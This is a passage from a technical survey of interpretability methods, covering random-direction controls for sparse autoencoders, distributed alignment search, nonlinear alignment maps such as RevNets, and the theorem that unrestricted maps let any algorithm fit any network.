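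Even 0.57 is above the 0.5 obtained by doing nothing. This is probably because the test uses labels to train a mask that selects which of 73,728 coefficients to transplant. With that many directions available, training can find a combination of random ones that makes a fairly effective edit. A successful edit with a learned mask is therefore weak evidence that any single direction it uses is a feature of the network.

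Shi and colleagues note that the encoder, biases and thresholds still learn when the directions are frozen, so these baselines are only partly random. They add that the RAVEL comparison is informative only at that one layer, because all versions scored close to 0.5 at a later layer of Gemma and a middle layer of Llama 3 8B. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

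Another control is to train an SAE on an untrained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that these SAEs often score about as well on interpretability and reconstruction as SAEs from trained models. The control distinguishes the two much better when the correct features are known. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Karvonen and colleagues that measured how well SAEs from models trained on chess games could reconstruct the board. The best SAE scored 0.85, an SAE from a randomly initialized model scored 0.01, and linear probes scored 0.98. The SAEs from trained models had found learned information, but less of it than the linear probes, which were trained with labels.

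The most relevant control for locating a variable requires a few coefficients to reproduce the effect of patching in a state from another prompt. According to Shi and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues ran this test in 2025 on GPT-2 Small, which had to choose the right name, and SAEs with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. Limiting the number of coefficients seems important because it prevents a large mask from making up for poor directions.

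One can also build the dictionary from how the network uses its states. Shi and colleagues describe Gurnee and colleagues' *Jacobian lens*, which finds, for each word in the vocabulary, the direction in which a small change to the state most affects the chance of producing that word, now or later in the text. These directions outnumber the dimensions, so the method approximates each concept by a sparse combination of them. With 16 directions, this approximation captured only 6% to 7% of the variance of a typical concept's vector. Yet swapping this part between two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest of the vector.

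Squared error penalizes an SAE only slightly for reconstructing such a small part of the state badly. If this result holds in other models, a dictionary used for swaps should be trained on the effects of edits as well as on reconstruction. However, the experiments used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication.

The evidence so far doesn't show that overcomplete dictionaries locate variables better than linear subspaces do. SAE features did poorly on MIB, but this doesn't show that dictionaries can't do better, because an SAE with the wrong directions would fail even where the correct dictionary would succeed. A fairer comparison would use a network with known feature directions. It would compare DAS with dictionary edits that use the true directions and edits that use learned ones, while increasing the number of features that vary.

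## Nonlinear maps and why unrestricted ones prove too much

For some codes, such as an onion code or a variable whose sign depends on another variable, no linear swap works. Researchers can keep the swap and replace the rotation in DAS with a more flexible function. But if the function is flexible enough, they can also get a high IIA for algorithms that the network doesn't use, and even in untrained networks.

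### From a rotation to any invertible map

An *alignment map* $\varphi$ converts a state into $n$ new coordinates. If it has an inverse, we can swap a variable by applying $\varphi$ to both states, copying the variable's coordinates from source to base, and applying $\varphi^{-1}$ to the result:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \varphi^{-1}\big(E\,\varphi(h_s) + (I - E)\,\varphi(h_b)\big).$$

Here $E$ is a diagonal matrix with 1s for the coordinates that belong to the variable and 0s elsewhere. When $\varphi(h) = Rh$, this is DAS.

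No linear swap can transplant $x$ in the code $h = (xy,\ y)$ from the previous section, where $x$ and $y$ are each 1 or −1, but a nonlinear map makes this possible. Let $\varphi$ multiply the first coordinate by the sign of the second (counting zero as positive). Since $y^2 = 1$, $\varphi(xy,\ y) = (x,\ y)$. The map is its own inverse, and swapping the first coordinate of $\varphi(h)$ transplants $x$ exactly for every pair of inputs.

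Researchers seldom know the right formula in advance, so they train a network to act as $\varphi$. It has to be flexible and exactly invertible, and a *reversible residual network* (RevNet) is both. Each of its layers splits the coordinates into two halves, $u$ and $v$, and computes

$$u' = u + F(v), \qquad v' = v + G(u'),$$

where $F$ and $G$ are small neural networks. To undo the layer, we compute $v = v' - G(u')$ and then $u = u' - F(v)$. This works whatever $F$ and $G$ are, so they need not be invertible themselves. Stacking more layers, or making $F$ and $G$ larger, allows more complicated maps.

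### When the map does the network's work

The sign-flipping map also shows what can go wrong. In the hierarchical equality task, let $x$ be 1 if the first two objects match and −1 if they don't, and let $y$ do the same for the last two. The correct answer is "true" exactly when $xy = 1$. Suppose a layer's state is $(xy,\ y)$ and the rest of the network only reads off the first coordinate. The network has already computed the answer by this layer, so no later layer combines the two equalities.

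Yet applying $\varphi$ gives us a left equality that we can swap. The base BBCD has state (−1, −1), which $\varphi$ maps to (1, −1). The source ABCC has state (−1, 1), which $\varphi$ leaves unchanged. Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (−1, −1), and $\varphi^{-1}$ maps this to (1, −1). The network then outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts. The output matches the algorithm's prediction for every other pair too, so the IIA is perfect.

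The success comes from $\varphi^{-1}$, which multiplies $x$ by $y$. That multiplication is the last step of the proposed algorithm, so the map performs a step that the later layers don't.

### Any algorithm fits any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Denis Sutter and colleagues, proves that this can happen for almost any task. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts and digital images.
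2. Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some state that makes the network rank it strictly above all the others.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable its own coordinate, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
5. The network gives the right output on every input.

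Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. Each layer has an invertible map, and under these maps every swap of values from real inputs gives the output the algorithm predicts.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in language models because the last layer may be unable to rank some tokens first, but they cite evidence that this is rare.

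The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. The first step is to choose $\varphi$ so that no two ordinary states share a value in any coordinate, which is possible because there are countably many such states and uncountably many real numbers. For example, if BBCD gets the coordinates (0.3, 0.7) and ABCC gets (0.4, 0.9), any one of these numbers is enough to identify its input.

Swapping the first coordinate gives (0.4, 0.7). No ordinary input has these coordinates, so we can choose where $\varphi^{-1}$ sends them. The 0.4 identifies the source as ABCC and the 0.7 identifies the base as BBCD, and for this pair the algorithm with a left equality predicts "true". We therefore let $\varphi^{-1}$ send (0.4, 0.7) to an unused state from which the network outputs "true". Such states exist by the third assumption. Because the network is continuous, each one is surrounded by a small region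 of others, which contains enough states for every mixture we need to map there.

A different algorithm has already computed the final answer at this layer, so swapping that variable should give the source's answer, "false". A second map can send the same mixture, (0.4, 0.7), to an unused state from which the network outputs "false". Both algorithms then have perfect IIA in the same network. These maps require only that the later layers can produce each output from some state at this layer.

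The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. The proof also relies on coordinates with unlimited precision. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, so a single 16-bit coordinate couldn't take a different value for each of a million inputs.

The fifth assumption matters less than it seems. When the base and source are different inputs, the swap always produces an unused mixture, and $\varphi^{-1}$ determines the output. The network's own answers matter only when nothing has been swapped. We should therefore expect that a network could reach a high IIA even if it can't do the task, and experiments confirm this.

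### Small networks

Sutter and colleagues repeated the original DAS experiment on hierarchical equality with 16 neurons per layer. They compared rotations with ten-layer RevNets, training each on 1.28 million swaps and testing it on 10,000 new ones. The IIA for the equalities was close to perfect in every layer with RevNets, but with rotations it fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original experiment.

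A researcher who used only rotations would conclude that the equalities are no longer separate by the third layer, while one who used only RevNets would conclude that they are still separate there. The example with the state $(xy,\ y)$ suggests how both results could arise. If the third layer has merged the equalities into an answer but still holds traces of them, a nonlinear map can separate them, exchange one, and merge them again.

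In untrained networks, the most complex maps still reached an IIA above 80%, compared with about 50% by chance. As training progressed, simpler maps reached a similar IIA.

The RevNets did fail on one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. The states preserved the object's identity, since no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same state. But in the third layer, the closest states that agreed on both equalities were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for states that differed on at least one. A map that recovers the object has to magnify these differences. A RevNet had enough capacity to memorize 1,000 training swaps, reaching an IIA above 99%, but not the full training set of about a million, where its IIA never exceeded 55% even on the training data.

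The most telling experiment uses networks whose algorithm is known. The inputs are three pairs of objects. Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ stand for "the first pair matches", "the second pair matches" and "the third pair matches". The correct answer is

$$(p \wedge q) \vee (q \wedge r) = q \wedge (p \vee r).$$

Two different algorithms compute the same function. One computes $p \wedge q$ and $q \wedge r$ and combines them with "or". The other computes $q$ and $p \vee r$ and combines them with "and". Sutter and colleagues trained a separate network to use each algorithm by swapping the values of designated second-layer neurons during training and rewarding the output the algorithm predicts.

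Rotations identified the right algorithm in both networks. The algorithm each network was trained on had essentially perfect IIA, while the other scored about 0.75 in the "or" network and about 0.65 in the "and" network. With RevNets, this difference almost disappeared in the "or" network and disappeared completely in the "and" network, where both algorithms scored perfectly.

This is strong evidence against unrestricted maps, because the RevNets supported an algorithm that the researchers knew to be wrong. It is weaker evidence for linear maps, because training put each variable in its own group of neurons, an arrangement that a rotation can find. If the network had learned the same algorithm with a nonlinear code, rotations might have scored low on both algorithms.

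### Names in Pythia

The same problem appears in language models. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the same kind of task as in the GPT-2 example, where the model must name the person who receives an object. The causal variable is again the position of the repeated name. They swapped half of the new coordinates at the middle layer.

RevNets reached 100% IIA in untrained models of every size. The 31M and 70M models don't learn the task even after full training, but RevNets could still align them with the algorithm. In the 410M model, which starts to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer RevNet scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their score roughly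 followed the model's own accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the rotations tracked what the model had really learned, but say they can't justify it formally. They also point out that IIA with rotations was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so a linear map too may contribute some of the solution.

A low score for a nonlinear map is also hard to interpret. In one of five further training runs, the 410M model learned the task but no map aligned well. The reported explanation is that the map was poorly trained. The map's training loss can stay flat for thousands of steps before it drops, so someone who stopped early could mistake the low score for evidence that the variable is absent.

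### Gains on a shared benchmark

Methods with nonlinear components have improved on DAS in practice. At the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop, the organizers invited researchers to submit new methods to MIB, the benchmark on which DAS had been the best baseline for locating causal variables. Hirlimann and colleagues entered two extensions of DAS. One passes the coordinates through a tanh function, which maps every number to between −1 and 1. The other adds a small feed-forward network before the tanh.

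The table gives the IIA from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Model and variable | DAS | With tanh | With feed-forward network and tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
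| Llama 3.1 8B, carry in addition | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answer position | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, answer position | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |

The gains on city attributes reach 15 points at the best layer, on a test set of 1,000 examples. The multiple-choice test has only 50 examples, so a lead of three or four points there could easily be due to chance. The tanh method didn't help at all with the carry, which was the hardest variable to locate in Llama with DAS.

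These results are weaker evidence for nonlinear codes than they appear. The feed-forward network is used only during training. If the final swap uses only the learned linear map, as this description implies, then the variable was already in a linear subspace and the new training procedure was better at finding it. The simpler tanh method did about as well, so the network's extra flexibility doesn't seem to explain the gains.

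The organizers reported no control on untrained networks. They cite the results of Sutter and colleagues and warn that a flexible featurizer may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. This control would be most useful for the city attributes, where the training set has 100,000 examples.

### A reply from defenders of causal abstraction

Philosophers have faced a similar problem. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, under a loose definition of "implementing a program", almost any physical object implements almost any program. David Chalmers replied that an object implements a program only if its parts correspond to the program's parts and influence each other in the same way. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) acknowledge that the new theorem still holds under this stricter requirement if nothing limits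 the map.

Geiger and colleagues accept the conclusion for a minimal notion of implementation. Researchers can use a map with perfect IIA to control the network, making it produce the answer to any question of the form "what would the algorithm output if this variable had that value?" But they argue that an algorithm can be implemented in this sense without explaining much. We usually want an explanation to predict what the network will do on untested inputs or after further training.

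One example from Geiger and colleagues is a circuit that stores the left equality and the final answer, the mirror image of the state $(xy,\ y)$ above. A simple map turns it into the algorithm with two separate equalities. Many people would deny that the circuit uses this algorithm, and they think this intuition is about what makes an explanation good.

Geiger and colleagues want an explanation to predict behavior on new inputs. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces and can say whether both pairs match or both differ, as opposed to only one pair matching. If the child does this by judging each pair and then comparing the judgments, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as the child can tell "up" from "down". This prediction works only if the arrows feed into the same internal variable as the faces did. A lookup table built from shapes and faces gives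 no reason to expect that. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model handles altered versions of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

The reply is reasonable, but if almost every algorithm is implemented, a perfect IIA from an unrestricted map can't show which one the network uses. That evidence has to come from predictions about new cases. The reply also doesn't settle which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks. They see some justification for linear maps, since later layers can easily use what a linear map can read. They also knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly (they count circles in a plane as linear), so the need for nonlinear maps in such models remains unproven.

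### Ways to restrict the map

Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a complex probe can learn a property instead of reading it from the state. One proposal was to report a probe's complexity along with its accuracy. For swaps, this would mean reporting the smallest map that reaches a given IIA. In Pythia-410M, this map became smaller during training, which suggests that training made the variable easier to access.

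No principle determines how large a map is too large, though. The map that multiplies one coordinate by the sign of another is tiny, but it can carry out the last step of the equality algorithm. It may be better to compare the map with the steps it could be doing for the network. A small map is much better evidence when the later layers have to do a long calculation that the map is too small to carry out than when the only remaining step is a single comparison.

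If a map does as well on an untrained network as on the trained one, its success isn't evidence about what training produced. But the trained 31M and 70M Pythia models had a lower IIA than their untrained versions, possibly because training had made the information that the map needs harder to reach, so an untrained network doesn't give a reliable lower limit. It therefore also helps to try fitting the same kind of map to a wrong algorithm in the trained network, which should not succeed. In the task with three pairs of objects, the rotations passed this control and the RevNets did not.

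When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the maps on different names, RevNets no longer aligned the untrained 410M model with the algorithm. Their earlier perfect score on that model had evidently depended on testing with names used to train the map. RevNets still aligned the trained model perfectly, and rotations did reasonably well on it.

Testing on new inputs doesn't always expose the problem. The objects in the equality task are random vectors, so practically every test object was new, yet RevNets still scored above 80% on untrained networks. A map that has learned a general rule for comparing vectors will pass such a test even if the network has learned nothing.

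A harder test would be to train the map on swaps of one variable at a time and then swap two variables from two different sources. If the state is a sum of separate parts, one for each variable, the double swap works automatically. If the map has only learned the right answers for single swaps, nothing in its training would make it get the double swap right. The equality experiments don't include this test, because a third of the training swaps for the algorithm with two equalities changed both.

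*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing IIA with a stricter measure, the *causal abstraction error*. IIA compares only outputs, so intermediate variables can have the wrong values without affecting it. The new measure can compare these variables as well. It also changes the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, to check that they have no influence.

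They tested more than thirty measures on ten systems, using known explanations and deliberately broken versions of them. Only causal measures that included the check on left-out parts reliably distinguished valid explanations from broken ones. The new measure passed every test and could reach a stable value with as few as 30 sampled interventions.

However, Méloux and colleagues wrote each system's map by hand, so the results don't show how a map trained to score well on the measure would perform. An unrestricted map could probably still pass. If two equalities determine the output, the lookup table can send every mixture to a state with the right output for those two values, whatever the leftover coordinates contain. The check also requires a more complete hypothesis. An explanation that includes only the left equality would fail, because the leftover coordinates still have to carry information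 about the other two objects.

Instead of a general-purpose network, researchers can use a formula that describes how they think the variable is stored, as with the scale-based edit for onion codes. At width 64, that edit has 2,176 learned parameters, about as many as the 2,016 that determine a rotation, so the form of the formula restricts it, not the number of parameters. But researchers have to guess the form of the code before they can test it.
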